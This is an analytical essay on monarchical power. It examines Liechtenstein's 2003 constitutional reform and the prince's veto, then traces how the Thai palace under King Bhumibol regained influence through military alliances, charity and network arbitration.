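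Its other objections followed largely from this one. The commission thought a prince with such powers should be subject to a constitutional court that could settle disputes, but the draft ended the court's role in settling them. His part in choosing judges could make people doubt their independence, particularly as judges of the Administrative Court would serve for only five years and might want another term. The draft did not define an emergency. The commission found it "astonishing" that the Princely House alone would regulate the succession. It saw the no-confidence procedure as an admission that the Prince governed personally, since voters would have no reason to censure a monarch who could not act alone.

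The government answered that the commission had failed to compare the draft with the constitution then in force. Bussjäger thinks this complaint was partly justified. The commission criticised the requirement of the Prince's sanction without mentioning that it already existed. But the comparison strengthens the commission's case on the Prince's power to dismiss the government, if Bussjäger is right that he previously needed the Landtag's agreement. The commission also had an answer to the general complaint. It accepted that the 1921 constitution had been no obstacle when Liechtenstein joined the Council of Europe in 1978, because other monarchies with old constitutions had become fully democratic in practice. But it feared that the new text would prevent the same development in Liechtenstein.

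The Princely House called the opinion illegitimate interference. Franz Matscher, the commission's Austrian member, also attacked it and accused his colleagues of helping the monarchy's opponents. He had written his own expert opinion on the dispute and had taken no part in adopting the commission's opinion. The commission's Swiss member, Giorgio Malinverni, defended it and called the Prince's initiative "anachronistic".

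Defenders of the reform, including the Princely House of Liechtenstein, also reply that the people can abolish the monarchy under Article 113. This argument has some force, because without that article the Prince could veto a republic. But the right to abolish the monarchy does not help a voter who wants to keep it and overturn a single veto. The commission similarly described the procedure as a final remedy for an extreme situation and not an effective counterweight to the Prince's powers.

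### The votes of 2011 and 2012

In 2004 Hans-Adam entrusted his son Alois, the Hereditary Prince, with exercising his powers. Article 13bis allows a reigning prince to do this to prepare for the succession. Hans-Adam remained Prince, but Alois now decided whether to sanction laws and had the same immunity from the courts.

In 2011 citizens brought an initiative to legalise abortion. Alois announced before the vote that he would refuse his sanction, and the initiative failed with 47.7 percent in favour. Marxer attributes the defeat partly to the announcement. This is plausible, since the vote was close and some supporters may have seen no point in voting for a law that could not take effect. However, others may have voted yes in protest, and the result alone does not show which group was larger. Veenendaal says that the announcement essentially nullified the referendum, because the initiative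 would not have become law even if a majority had supported it.

Campaigners responded with an initiative to end the Prince's veto over laws approved by popular vote. The Prince could have vetoed the initiative too, because it was a constitutional amendment, but voters rejected it in 2012, with 23.6 percent in favor. If turnout was similar in both votes, about half the people who had supported legal abortion in 2011 did not support ending the veto that could have blocked it.

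Veenendaal offers some reasons for this loyalty. People who criticise the Prince risk being treated as outsiders in a close-knit society, and disputes over the monarchy have divided families and colleagues. Hans-Adam has called his opponents "enemies" and elected politicians "the oligarchy". Social pressure can discourage people from campaigning, but it is a less convincing explanation for a secret vote. Three-quarters of the vote is hard to explain unless many people wanted the Prince to keep his veto, or at least preferred that to another quarrel with him.

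The 2003 settlement has lasted. Alois was still acting for his father in 2025, and Article 2 of the constitution still places state power in the Prince and the people together (Constitute Project, *Liechtenstein 1921 (rev. 2020)*). Relations with the Venice Commission have become more cordial. In April 2026 its president, Marta Cartabia, gave an online welcome address at a conference in Vaduz for the Constitutional Court's hundredth anniversary (Venice Commission 2026).

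### Whether a rarely used veto shapes laws

A single recorded refusal in a century could mean that the Prince seldom matters, or that politicians seldom send him anything he would refuse. A simple model shows how the second could happen. Suppose that, on a scale of reform, the existing law is at 0, the Prince's preferred law is at 3 and the Landtag's is at 10. The Prince will sign any law closer to 3 than the existing law is, which means anything between 0 and 6. A Landtag that knows this passes a law just short of 6, and the Prince signs it. No veto is recorded, but the Landtag has given up about four of the ten points it wanted. If the Prince preferred a law at 7, he would sign the Landtag's full reform, and his veto would make no difference.

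The model works only if politicians know what the Prince wants. In Liechtenstein they have good opportunities to find out, because the government drafts bills and its head reports to the Prince. The government also needs the Prince's confidence to stay in office, so it has reason to settle disagreements with him before a bill reaches the Landtag. Marxer concludes that the veto forces everyone to look for laws that can win both a popular majority and the Prince's sanction.

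Popular initiatives leave less room for such bargaining, because the sponsors' finished text goes to the voters if the Landtag rejects it. If the veto works mainly through private bargaining, open clashes should occur mostly over initiatives. The best-known cases, the hunting law of 1961, the rival constitutional draft of 2003 and the abortion proposal of 2011, were all popular initiatives, although initiatives made up only 37 of the 111 popular votes Marxer counts in the constitution's first hundred years. This is a small sample, and the unsigned bill of 1992 came from the Landtag, but that was two weeks after the Prince had threatened to dissolve it.

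Agreement between the Prince and the politicians could still explain much of the lack of open conflict. The two large parties, both monarchist, may often want the same laws as the Prince, in which case his veto does not constrain them. Only evidence of bills that ministers changed or dropped after talking to him could show how often he gets his way in private, and such talks leave little public record.

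The one formal refusal of a law is poor evidence of the Prince's power. The Prince rejected a hunting law that 51 percent of voters had approved in 1961, but both parties in the Landtag wanted him to. They quickly passed an improved version, which 54.6 percent of voters accepted. Alois's 2011 threat to refuse the abortion initiative is better evidence, because it made the initiative futile before anyone had voted, and he never had to refuse a law.

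## How the Thai palace rebuilt its position under King Bhumibol, 1946 to 1973

King Bhumibol Adulyadej came to the Thai throne in 1946, fourteen years after revolutionaries had reduced the monarchy to a formality. He therefore lacked the wide legal powers that the princes of Liechtenstein had inherited but seldom used. He and his advisers rebuilt the monarchy's position mainly through an alliance with generals who had seized the government and needed someone to make their rule look legitimate. Little of this recovery appears in legal texts, because Thailand had no constitution in force for much of the period when the palace gained the most.

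### What the revolution of 1932 took and what it left

Thailand, then called Siam, was an absolute monarchy until June 1932, when a group of officers and civilian officials known as the People's Party took power in a bloodless coup. They made King Prajadhipok a figurehead and limited his powers with a constitution. *Thailand in Crisis* (Lockhart, Montesano and Peleggi, 2009) describes how the new rulers promoted this constitution as sacred and added it to the official trinity of nation, religion and king.

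Some Thai revolutionaries had already seen a danger in keeping a king with limited powers in 1912. *Disguised Republic and Virtual Absolutism* (Tejapira, 2023) describes a failed plot that year by a group of junior officers. The radicals among them wanted a republic because they feared that a king who stayed on the throne might one day put himself above the law again. The moderates outvoted them, and a new recruit betrayed the plot before it could begin.

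The People's Party took the same risk. According to *Reflections on the Sarit Regime and the Process of Political Change* (Chaloemtiarana, 1978), there was talk of a republic, but the leaders backed down, asked the throne's forgiveness and let the constitution appear as a gift from a benevolent king. They needed his blessing because constitutional government was a foreign idea that few people in the country understood. Appearing to give the constitution let the king keep moral superiority over the men who had defeated him. Royal approval remained the accepted way to make a government legitimate, and everything the palace later regained started from that role.

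The palace's position was weak at first. Prajadhipok argued with the new government over his prerogatives and abdicated in 1935. The historian Somsak Jeamteerasakul, whose work Tejapira summarises, thinks the king could have accepted the constitution as long as a loyal man was prime minister, and that he gave up because a coup had removed that man. Prajadhipok's successor, Ananda Mahidol, was a young boy who spent most of his reign in Switzerland. Field Marshal Phibun Songkhram, one of the officers who took part in the 1932 revolution, was prime minister from 1938 to 1944. He disliked the monarchy and presented himself as the leader whom the nation should obey without question.

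In June 1946, six months after returning to Bangkok, King Ananda died in the Grand Palace from a single bullet to the head. Nobody has satisfactorily explained his death. His brother Bhumibol succeeded him at eighteen. According to *A Hollow Crown* (McCargo, 2007), Bhumibol had also grown up mostly in Switzerland and could barely speak Thai. Neither Phibun's nationalist officers nor the left-liberals around the prime minister, Pridi Banomyong, saw much value in having a king.

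### The royalists return and lose again

Ananda's death helped the royalists because it happened while Pridi was in office, so they could accuse him of involvement. The army also wanted to be rid of Pridi. In 1947 it overthrew the government in a coup that began a quarter-century of military rule, and Pridi went into exile. Lockhart and colleagues call the alliance between army and royalists a marriage of convenience. The royalists wanted to write as many royal prerogatives as possible into law, while the officers wanted a king with minimal authority, and the constitutions of the following years shifted between these positions.

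The 1949 constitution was written when royalists were dominant. It lasted until November 1951, when military and police officers announced on the radio that they had suspended it and restored the 1932 constitution. Thailand now had a single-chamber parliament, and the government appointed half its members. According to Country Studies' *November 1951 Coup*, the officers justified the change by citing the danger of communist aggression. Bhumibol returned to Thailand shortly afterwards, becoming the first adult monarch to live in the Bangkok palace since 1935.

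Much of what scholars write about the palace in these years comes from *The King Never Smiles* (2006), a critical biography of Bhumibol by the American journalist Paul Handley. *Thailand's Second Triumvirate* (Rattanasengchanh 2012), a master's thesis, relies on it heavily. By this account, Phibun, who was prime minister again, ousted royalists who had dominated parliament and government for four years. The reorganised assembly had 123 members, 103 of them from the police or the armed forces. The king refused to sign the restored constitution and the palace boycotted the elections, but neither protest changed anything. Bhumibol's refusal did not have the effect it would have in Liechtenstein, because the men he defied controlled the troops and could carry on without his signature.

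The royalists lost in a few days what they had spent four years putting into law. They had helped the army remove Pridi, and once he was gone, the army no longer needed them. The palace had no soldiers of its own and did not yet have a large enough public following to make the officers hesitate.

### Six years of friction with Phibun

After 1951 the palace worked to gain a following. The king's advisers, chiefly princes and Privy Council members, filled his days with ceremonies, charity and religious events. Kukrit Pramoj, a royalist politician, founded the newspaper *Siam Rath*, which argued for the monarchy and attacked Phibun. The king also attended police ceremonies and often visited the Border Patrol Police training camp, although the police chief, Phao Siyanon, was harassing royalists on Phibun's behalf. Two scholars cited by Rattanasengchanh found that the Border Patrol Police came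 to believe it had a special duty to protect the king.

Phibun fought back and won the disputes he could settle by order. He introduced a law to break up large landholdings, including the palace's, and distribute the land. Bhumibol refused to sign it but gave way under pressure. The royalists then proposed that the royal couple tour the country to promote anti-communism, and Phibun agreed after foreign officials pressed him. Large crowds met the king at every major stop, and Phibun cancelled the remaining trips.

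Phibun was less successful in competing with the king for public esteem. Both men wanted to be the country's foremost patron of Buddhism, and in October 1956 Bhumibol temporarily became a monk. Phibun, an elderly field marshal who would later preside over rigged elections, could hardly match that. Donors to royal charities earned religious merit, and the anthropologist Christine Gray found that businesses that gave money often gained commercial connections too.

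The United States was already helping the palace because American officials wanted Thais to see communism as the enemy of something they loved, and the king was the obvious choice. The United States Information Service, the American government's publicity agency abroad, broadcast Bhumibol's compositions. In 1956 it had eight mobile teams showing films that contrasted the royal couple with the communist menace. The agency was promoting the king even though the American embassy supported his rival, Phibun.

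By the end of 1956 the king was popular, but he still could not overrule the prime minister on anything. By this report's test, he had not yet regained any power. In the two clear contests of power, over the constitution and the land law, the palace resisted and lost.

### The coup of 1957

Phibun's own position was also weak. He had lost much of his influence in the army and depended on a balance between Phao and Sarit Thanarat, the army's commander-in-chief. Phao had 48,000 police, whom the Central Intelligence Agency trained and financed, and a monopoly on the opium trade. Sarit had 45,000 soldiers and the support of American military advisers.

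Phibun won a general election in February 1957 that his opponents called the dirtiest ever. Students protested, and Sarit, who had taken no part in the election, told them he sympathised. According to accounts that Rattanasengchanh collects, Bhumibol refused to recognise the new government and said in a public speech that it should remove the assembly members whom Phibun had appointed. These members were Phibun's main base of support. Royalists also spread a rumour that Phao intended to arrest the king.

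On 16 September Sarit's tanks entered Bangkok, and Phibun and Phao went into exile. Two hours after the announcement of the coup, Sarit went to the palace and obtained a royal decree that imposed martial law and named him military "Defender of the Capital".

Scholars disagree about how willingly Bhumibol signed the decree. Chaloemtiarana, in his book on Sarit, thinks the king probably had no choice. Handley takes the speed of the decree as a sign that the palace was in the plot. Rattanasengchanh leans towards Handley's view because the *Bangkok Post* reported that the king had given his support freely, though he concedes that the newspaper may have had an interest in saying so. The speed is weak evidence, since a king facing a general with tanks in the streets might also sign quickly. The palace's behaviour between February and September is better evidence, because a king who had publicly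 attacked Phibun's supporters for months did not need much forcing to accept Phibun's removal. He may still have disliked Sarit, whom he had thought corrupt and uncouth, according to the historian Kobkua Suwannathat-Pian.

Sarit spent much of the following year in the United States for medical treatment, while the government he had left behind fell into disorder. He returned secretly in October 1958, carried out a second coup against his own appointees, and abolished the constitution. He visited the king on the day of the coup and obtained his approval. Sarit had complained of corruption and fraud in 1957, but now he claimed to be saving the monarchy, Buddhism and the nation from communism.

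### What Sarit and the palace gave each other

Sarit needed the king more than Phibun had. Phibun could claim the authority of the 1932 revolution, but Sarit had played no part in it. Sarit had also just abolished the constitution and had no elected parliament behind him. That left the throne's traditional role of conferring legitimacy on rulers. Chaloemtiarana argues that Phibun had neglected this role and that Sarit exploited this weakness.

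Sarit combined two traditional ideas of kingship. In the older one, described in a famous stone inscription, the ruler is a stern father to his people. In the other, which came from the Khmer court, he is a god-king. Sarit took the father's role for himself, as prime minister, and left the sacred role to Bhumibol, whose blessing then extended to Sarit's government. Chaloemtiarana (2007), in *Thailand*, presents the relationship between the two offices as symbiotic. Sarit could raise the king's standing as much as he liked, and he must have supposed that doing so would not take any decisions out of his hands.

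In return, he gave the palace nearly everything Phibun had withheld. He returned control of royal property, a change a later king would build on, and raised the palace's budget to almost 28 million baht, after which it grew every year. He let the king travel, restored some of the prerogatives earlier governments had removed, and enforced the law against insulting the monarch. When his government published its reasons for closing newspapers in 1958, it listed offending the monarchy first.

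Sarit also gave the king a place in the official theory of the state. His government rejected Western democracy as divisive and proposed a "Thai way", in which a strong executive would represent the popular will without elections. The royalists Prince Dhani Nivat and Srivisarn Vacha, a privy councillor, went further and argued that the monarchy was all the constitution and representation the people required. This suited both the king and the generals while they agreed. In a dispute, the theory would favour the king, because it made him the people's representative and left the generals with no claim to rule except his approval.

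In return for the alliance, the palace overlooked how Sarit governed. He sat on the boards of 27 companies, and when he died in December 1963 his fortune came to about 150 million dollars. His conduct seems to have done the king's reputation little harm. It may even have helped, since the public could compare Sarit's directorships with the king's fundraising for flood victims.

### How the palace built its standing

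Royal ceremonies presented Bhumibol to the public as both a traditional and a modern figure. Under Sarit's successor, Thanom Kittikachorn, he and Queen Sirikit might open a dam or a highway, attend the old rite of the first spring ploughing, or certify a newly found white elephant, an animal that Thais regarded as a good omen. *Thailand*, a Time magazine report from those years, called him "more than ever the throne behind the power". The description was apt because the generals held power and the king gave their rule its justification.

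The same report noted that nearly every Thai household had a picture of the king. The United States Information Service had been distributing these pictures. In the early 1960s its teams visited villages, above all in the poor north-east, with health care, films about the king's activities and a portrait of him for every household, along with a map of Thailand. People may have hung the portrait gladly, but not all of them had sought it out, so the pictures don't by themselves show spontaneous devotion.

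Bhumibol resumed his provincial tours, now with the government's support. He took a close interest in farming and irrigation, and used the tours to involve himself in the details of local development. The royal projects grew out of this involvement, and Michael Montesano, one of the historians in Lockhart and colleagues, calls them a central feature of the reign. He cites a history by Chanida Chitbandit that divides the projects into four eras, the second of which was development for national security. In that era, the king's interest in irrigation and the army's interest in controlling the countryside drew them to the same villages.

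Charity, more than anything else, gave the palace a role that did not depend on the government's budget. Donors to a royal fund gained merit, and perhaps business contacts. The king distributed the money in his own name, so recipients had him to thank. The government accepted this because it saved money. The *Bangkok Post* wrote in 1958 that royal fundraising had provided hospitals and schools without draining public funds.

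Bhumibol raised 884,000 baht (about $44,200) during a cholera outbreak and 10.8 million baht (about $540,000) after a great storm in the south. The storm appeal raised the equivalent of more than a third of the palace's 28 million baht budget.

The palace's ties with the armed forces grew partly through honours and ceremonial posts. Sarit had received seven appointments to the Royal Guard, three of them in 1957, and Rattanasengchanh suggests that his connection with the palace may have begun there. Sarit later described the army's task as protecting the monarchy. Rattanasengchanh believes that by the time Sarit died, officers were loyal to the king and no longer to one strongman. That date is probably too early, because Thanom and his deputy, Praphat Charusathien, governed for another ten years, and nothing in the record of those years shows officers choosing the king's orders over theirs.

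American support grew with the war in Indochina. Economic aid to Thailand totaled $176 million between 1958 and 1963. Most of it went through Sarit and strengthened him first, but the palace also gained from the stability and investment that came with it. In the summer of 1960 the king and queen toured the United States, where Bhumibol addressed Congress and issued a joint statement with President Eisenhower. In 1966, according to Handley, Bhumibol urged Washington to escalate the war against North Vietnam.

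All this depended on a communist threat that hardly existed inside Thailand at the time. In 1961 the American ambassador, Kenneth Young, reported that he did not believe the country had a significant communist underground. But the danger in Laos and Vietnam was real enough to keep American money coming. Anti-communism also gave Sarit a reason to arrest his critics and gave the palace a cause that no one in power would oppose.

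### Did the generals lose control of a symbol, or did the palace plan its return?

One reading of these years is that the generals used the king as a symbol and later found that they could not control him. Two well-known critics of military rule reached conclusions similar to the first part of this reading. Pridi, writing from exile in 1973, and the political scientist Benedict Anderson, writing in 1977, both compared Thailand's military rulers to Japanese shoguns, who governed while a sacred emperor reigned, and likened the king to a protective idol. Tejapira concludes that Thailand under Sarit and Thanom was a republic in disguise, run by a military dictator. Pridi had reason to resent both the generals and the royalists, but the shogun comparison fits the known facts. Lockhart and colleagues also find little open royal intervention in national affairs before 1973.

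Handley gives the palace much more credit. In McCargo's summary, Handley portrays Bhumibol as the main architect of a lifelong project to turn an unpopular monarchy that had more than once come close to abolition into the strongest part of the Thai state. Sarit saw the monarchy as a junior partner that would support military dominance, while Bhumibol worked with Sarit to raise his own standing and expand royal charity and business.

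McCargo admires Handley's book but thinks it concentrates too much on the king. It is hard to know how far Bhumibol was responsible for what others did in his name, and McCargo thinks that by the 1990s a loose network of allies was managing royal interests largely without him. The objection applies even more strongly to the 1950s, when Bhumibol was in his twenties and new to the country. Handley writes that princes and privy councillors were still directing him in Sarit's first years. It is safer to say that the palace had a plan to rebuild its position and that the king gradually took it up.

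The six years under Phibun suggest that the palace was more than an instrument of the generals. No general was using it in those years, yet it had begun most of its later methods before Sarit took power, including the tours, the charity, the friendly newspaper and the visits to armed units. It therefore wanted to recover its position from the start. But these methods made the king popular without giving him power over decisions as long as the prime minister could cancel a tour or force him to sign. In 1957 the palace's aims hardly changed, but the army commander's attitude did.

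Until 1973, the generals' mistake was not obvious, because Bhumibol approved of what they were doing. As with the Prince of Monaco, this agreement does not show who would have won a dispute. Asa Kumpha, a Thai historian whose research Tejapira reports, describes the king's authority as growing gradually under the dictatorship and maturing only when the dictatorship ended.

The generals overlooked how hard it would be to take back what they had given the king. They could have cancelled a budget or a travel permit, as Phibun did, but they could not easily undo the public's reverence, because any general who humiliated the king would also have destroyed the source of his own legitimacy. Bhumibol also outlived Sarit, who died in the month that the king turned 36. Sarit's successors inherited his government without his personal authority, while the king kept everything he had built up. When a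 student-led uprising broke out against Thanom and Praphat in October 1973, Bhumibol was free to give his approval to someone else.

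## King Bhumibol as political arbiter, 1973 to 2016

The uprising of October 1973 was the first crisis in which King Bhumibol openly helped to decide who would govern Thailand. He did so again over the next three decades, although he had few formal powers. His influence came from arbitrating between rivals for power. He could not enforce his verdicts, so this influence lasted only while the rivals accepted them.

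Generals with troops might accept a king's verdict because they fear losing those troops. Suppose a government has the support of 100 army units and its opponents have 80. If the king sides with the opponents and 15 units follow him, the government trails 85 to 95. If only five follow him, it still leads 95 to 85 and can ignore him. The king's verdict decides the outcome when the sides are closely matched and enough people on the side he rules against revere him more than they trust their own leaders. Leaders who expect such desertions will give way early, so the number of people who would have followed the king may never be tested.

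Tejapira (2016), in *The Irony of Democratization and the Decline of Royal Hegemony in Thailand*, calls King Bhumibol's position "royal hegemony", meaning leadership that people follow by consent. By the 1980s, the king had won over the army commanders, the urban middle class and even former communist fighters. Tejapira argues that at the height of his influence, Bhumibol had more informal power than some of the absolute kings before him.

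### Six crises

| Crisis | Who was fighting | What the king did | Who obeyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Student-led protesters and the military government | Received fleeing protesters and named a new prime minister | The ruling generals, who had lost part of the army | Civilian government and elections |
| October 1976 | Police and right-wing groups against left-wing students | Did not stop the massacre | Nobody had a verdict to obey | A royalist government, which the army removed in 1977 |
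| April 1981 | Rebel colonels against the government of General Prem | Left Bangkok and joined Prem | Most of the army | The coup collapsed within days |
| May 1992 | Protesters against a prime minister from the army | Rebuked both leaders on television | Both leaders | The prime minister resigned |
| 2006 | Protesters, and later the army, against Thaksin Shinawatra | Asked the courts to act, then endorsed a coup | Judges and officers, but not Thaksin's voters | Thaksin's allies won the next election |
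| 2013 to 2014 | Protesters against Yingluck Shinawatra | Gave no public verdict | Nobody had a verdict to obey | A coup and military rule |

On the morning of 14 October 1973, demonstrators climbed the palace fence to escape police beatings, and the royal family came out in casual clothes and expressed sympathy. In *Thailand's Hyper-royalism* (2016), Winichakul treats this scene as the symbol of the monarchy's rise to political power. The ruling generals fell that evening, but they might well have fallen without the king. Winichakul's earlier essay, *Toppling democracy* (2008), attributes their fall to a rival faction in the army and, less certainly, to an agreement between that faction and the palace.

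The choice of their successor is better evidence of Bhumibol's power. He named Sanya Thammasak, the rector of Thammasat University, where many of the protesters studied. According to Kumpha's *Dynamics of Network Monarchy*, Sanya had also sat on the Privy Council, the king's body of advisers, since 1968. These positions made him acceptable to the students and someone the palace could trust.

In 1976 the king made no comparable attempt to find someone both sides could accept. Communists had taken power in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia the year before, and royalists saw Thailand's radical students as the same enemy. On 6 October police and right-wing militias killed students at Thammasat University in Bangkok, and the army seized power that evening. Winichakul points out that the king did not intervene to stop this massacre or the one in 2010, when soldiers suppressed protests in Bangkok.

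The palace still did not control its allies after its enemies were defeated. The government that followed the 1976 coup, led by the royalist judge Thanin Kraivichien, lasted only a year before generals overthrew it. Kumpha finds that some members of the elite then kept their distance from the palace, and that the army had more bargaining power with the palace under the next prime minister, General Kriangsak Chamanan, than it did later.

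On 1 April 1981, a group of colonels known as the Young Turks seized Bangkok from Prem Tinsulanonda, the prime minister and army commander. The royal family joined Prem in Nakhon Ratchasima, a garrison city in the north-east. This showed officers which side the king was on, and the rebellion collapsed within three days with little fighting. Prem also had loyal troops in the provinces, so the king's support was not the only reason the colonels lost. But it made it hard for them to claim that they were defending the monarchy, the usual excuse for a coup. Farrelly (2013), in *Why democracy struggles*, counts 19 coups and attempted coups since 1932, and argues that Thais have largely accepted defence of the monarchy as a reason for overthrowing elected governments.

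In May 1992 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against Suchinda Kraprayoon, a general who had helped lead a coup the year before and had since become prime minister. The king intervened only after soldiers had fired into the crowds and killed people. He summoned Suchinda and the protest leader, Chamlong Srimuang, and scolded them on live television as they lay prostrate before him. According to Kumpha, he told the two men to find a way to restore calm. Chamlong sent the protesters home and Suchinda resigned, so the king got a change of government without openly demanding one. This is the clearest case of arbitration in the reign, because both sides gave up something they had been willing to fight for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Mixed Legacy of King Bhumibol Adulyadej* calls 1992 probably the high point of his reign.

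Politicians then hurried to follow even his suggestions. In December 1993 Bhumibol said in a speech that the country should build dams on the Pa Sak and Nakhon Nayok rivers. Within a year, Kumpha writes, the government was pressing ahead with both.

### The judges and the army take over

The crisis of 2006 began with Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire who had won the elections of 2001 and 2005. Tejapira recounts in *Toppling Thaksin* that the first big rally against Thaksin was swelled by his family's tax-free sale of its $1.9 billion stake in the Shin Corporation. Chamlong, who had knelt before the king in 1992, helped lead the movement against Thaksin. The opposition boycotted an election on 2 April, and protesters asked the king to choose a new prime minister to replace him.

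Their legal argument rested on Article 7 of the constitution, under which the customs of Thailand's "democratic regime of government with the King as Head of State" governed any case that the written rules did not cover. The constitution did not make clear who decided what those customs were. On 25 April Bhumibol replied that Article 7 did not let him appoint a prime minister, and asked the courts to resolve the crisis. Eugénie Mérieau, a scholar of Thai constitutional law, observes in the Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia that by refusing he acted as the article's final interpreter.

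The Constitutional Court soon annulled the election, but Thaksin could expect to win a new one, and on 19 September the army overthrew him. The king endorsed the coup. His appeal to the judges had succeeded only in that Thaksin's existing opponents acted on it. Thaksin's supporters did not accept the result, and his allies won the 2007 election under a constitution that the coup-makers had sponsored to weaken them.

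In late 2013 Thaksin's sister Yingluck, prime minister since 2011, tried to pass an amnesty that would have let him return from exile. Protesters occupied government offices and central Bangkok for six months, disrupted an election, and demanded an unelected government. About 30 people died and more than 800 were injured.

Tejapira argues that the protesters were deliberately recreating the conditions of 1973. A palace official had once said Bhumibol believed the monarchy should involve itself fully in politics only in a "political vacuum", when government and parliament had both stopped working, and should withdraw as soon as someone had filled it. The king may have meant this as a limit on himself, but it also showed people who wanted him to intervene how to make him do so.

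But this time Bhumibol gave no speech. The Constitutional Court annulled the election and dismissed Yingluck, and on 22 May 2014 the army commander, Prayut Chan-o-cha, took power. The king had been ill for years, and the public did not know his true condition. The junta ruled in his name, but that is very weak evidence of what he wanted.

### Network monarchy

The televised audience of 1992 was exceptional. The political scientist Duncan McCargo argues that the palace usually worked through other people, a system he named "network monarchy" in 2005. *Network Monarchy* describes a wide circle of allies who acted on the palace's behalf, which made it hard to tell who had decided what.

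Bhumibol exercised influence through trusted intermediaries, above all Prem Tinsulanonda. Prem was prime minister from 1980 to 1988, then joined the Privy Council and became its president in 1998. McCargo finds that the ageing king intervened personally less often after 1992, and that Prem and other privy councillors handled most crises for him. Prem had also commanded the army, which gave officers reasons to listen to him apart from his ties to the king.

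The intermediaries did not always need orders. In a Nordic Asia Podcast interview, McCargo recalls that he fetched his own coffee between classes when he taught in Leeds, while his students in Shanghai had a cup waiting for him after the first class without being asked. Similarly, a Thai official might do what he thought would please the king and expect a reward. Because the king had not ordered the action, he could deny responsibility if it went badly.

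The system depended on appointments. In his 2005 article, McCargo presents Prem's main task as getting the right people into the right jobs, and Prem closely watched military promotions. Kumpha describes "palace-line" civil servants who had an ordinary superior in their ministry but also looked to the palace for honours and guidance. An arbiter with friends in senior posts hears about disputes early, can settle many of them before the public notices, and has some assurance that officers and judges will want to carry out his verdict.

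Thaksin threatened this arrangement because he, too, had allies to promote, and the senior posts he gave them were no longer available to the palace's allies. McCargo and his colleague Ukrist Pathmanand had been studying Thaksin's connections in the army, the police, the civil service and business. After an insurgency in the far south flared up in January 2004, McCargo saw officers loyal to the prime minister competing with officers closer to Prem.

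The network gave Bhumibol influence but not control. McCargo writes that the king tried to expand his political influence but was "ultimately unable to achieve domination", and reports Bhumibol's complaint that he never got what he wanted. The network's members had their own careers and quarrels, and could misread the king or use his name for their own purposes.

Because the concept of network monarchy allows that people can serve the king without instructions, a scholar can use it to attribute almost anything royalists do to the monarchy. Nishizaki (2023), in *"Ambiguous" Network Monarchy as Problematic Euphoric Couplet*, complains that McCargo has never properly defined who belongs to the network or how it operates. McCargo partly concedes this in New Mandala's *Interview with Professor Duncan McCargo*, where he calls his 2005 article a "simplistic sketch", although he thinks the 2006 coup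 bore out its main argument.

Nishizaki also disputes that Bhumibol created the network. He traced the marriages and family ties of Anand Panyarachun, the civilian who became prime minister after Suchinda, and found connections to princely and official families from before 1932. New Mandala's *Thailand's network monarchy revisited* reports his conclusion that Bhumibol inherited the network and expanded it. This is probably right about the families, but it does not explain Prem, a soldier whose importance came from his career and the king's trust.

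### Was the king running the country?

While McCargo describes a way of exerting influence, Winichakul describes a whole regime, which he calls "royal democracy", in which Thailand had parties, elections and a parliament but real power remained with the monarchy. He traces its design to the royalist constitution of 1949, which created the Privy Council and an appointed upper house. After 1932, "above politics" meant that royalty must keep out of politics, but after 1973 it came to mean that the palace stood over the politicians.

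Winichakul thinks constant celebration helped to sustain this regime. He lists more than thirty special royal occasions between 1976 and 2015, most of which the country celebrated for a whole year. His account explains why elected politicians competed to show deference, and why so few people asked what the palace was doing. But it probably overstates how much the palace controlled. Thaksin governed for more than five years despite growing royalist hostility, and if the palace had already held the real power, it should not have needed a military coup to remove him.

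Mérieau (2016), in *Thailand's Deep State, Royal Power and the Constitutional Court (1997–2015)*, uses "deep state" for unelected officials, soldiers and judges who protect the established order whoever wins elections. She argues that as the king aged, members of the elite tried to transfer his role as arbiter to the Constitutional Court so that the role would outlast him.

Drafts of successive constitutions support her claim about the intention. In 1997 an early draft of Article 7 had the Constitutional Court interpret unwritten custom, but the drafters later removed the reference to the court. In 2007 drafters proposed that the presidents of the three highest courts choose an interim cabinet in a crisis, but dropped the idea under public pressure. A 2016 draft again gave the Constitutional Court the role of interpreting custom. The events of 2014 also fit her claim, since the judges acted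 without a royal speech.

McCargo doubts that the judges were so purposeful. In his research on the court, he found them hesitant and nervous, partly because the palace sent mixed signals and at times seemed sympathetic to Yingluck. The court had also acquitted Thaksin of concealing assets in 2001, which it would probably not have done if it were devoted to stopping him. His objection is a good argument against a single coordinated plan, but judges who are confused about what the palace wants can still rule repeatedly against the same side, and from 2006 they mostly did.

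Defenders of the king reject all three accounts. Bowornsak Uwanno, a royalist lawyer who helped draft several constitutions, calls the monarchy the nation's "Supreme Arbitrator and Conciliator". In his view, Thais followed Bhumibol's advice in 1973, 1992 and 2006 because he was impartial and kept within the law. Royalist scholars also cite the three rights that Bagehot allowed a monarch. Tejapira points out that these come from a single paragraph of a book in which Bagehot calls the mature English monarchy a disguised republic. Many royalists wanted a more active king than Bagehot described. Kamnoon Sidhisamarn, a leader of the protests against Thaksin, accepted that "the King can do no wrong" but not that he "can do nothing".

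The defenders are right that Bhumibol sometimes held back. In April 2006 he refused to name a prime minister, although a large crowd would have applauded him for doing so. But Bowornsak's examples leave out 1976, when the king did not stop the killing, and the September 2006 coup that followed the king's speech. Bowornsak's theory of sovereignty also fits badly with a king who acts only in emergencies. He holds that king and people share sovereignty, and that after a coup all of it returns to the king until he grants a new constitution, so the king's legal position would be strongest just after soldiers have taken away the people's share.

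Thais could not debate any of this freely, because the law against insulting the monarch carried up to fifteen years in prison. Their long public silence about the king's political role is poor evidence that they agreed with it. McCargo recounts that when Yale University Press was about to publish Handley's biography in 2006, Bowornsak, then cabinet secretary, went to the United States to lobby Yale alumni such as George H. W. Bush. Yale delayed the book until after the main celebrations of the king's sixty years on the throne.

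### Personal authority and the authority of the office

Any Thai king could appoint privy councillors and sign laws, and the law protected him from insult. Bhumibol also had a personal authority that rested on what people thought of him, and his successor would have to earn his own. When Bhumibol summoned Prime Minister Suchinda Kraprayoon and the protest leader Chamlong Srimuang in May 1992, he had been king for almost 46 years and Suchinda had been prime minister for about six weeks. A new king with the same legal powers could have summoned the two men, but it is doubtful that they would have given way so quickly.

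Winichakul thought in 2016 that the succession was the weak point of royal democracy, because the system depended so heavily on Bhumibol's charisma. Mérieau, however, argues that scholars attribute too much to the qualities of particular kings and too little to constitutional ideas and practices, according to *Generative Constitutional Bricolage from Thailand to Authoritarianism Elsewhere*, a review of her later book. She has a point about the long run, since the royalist constitution of 1949 gave later kings a Privy Council and terms for describing their role. But Bhumibol was king under that constitution too, and in 1951 officers abolished it over his objections. He had far more authority in 1992, after four decades of tours, charity and alliances.

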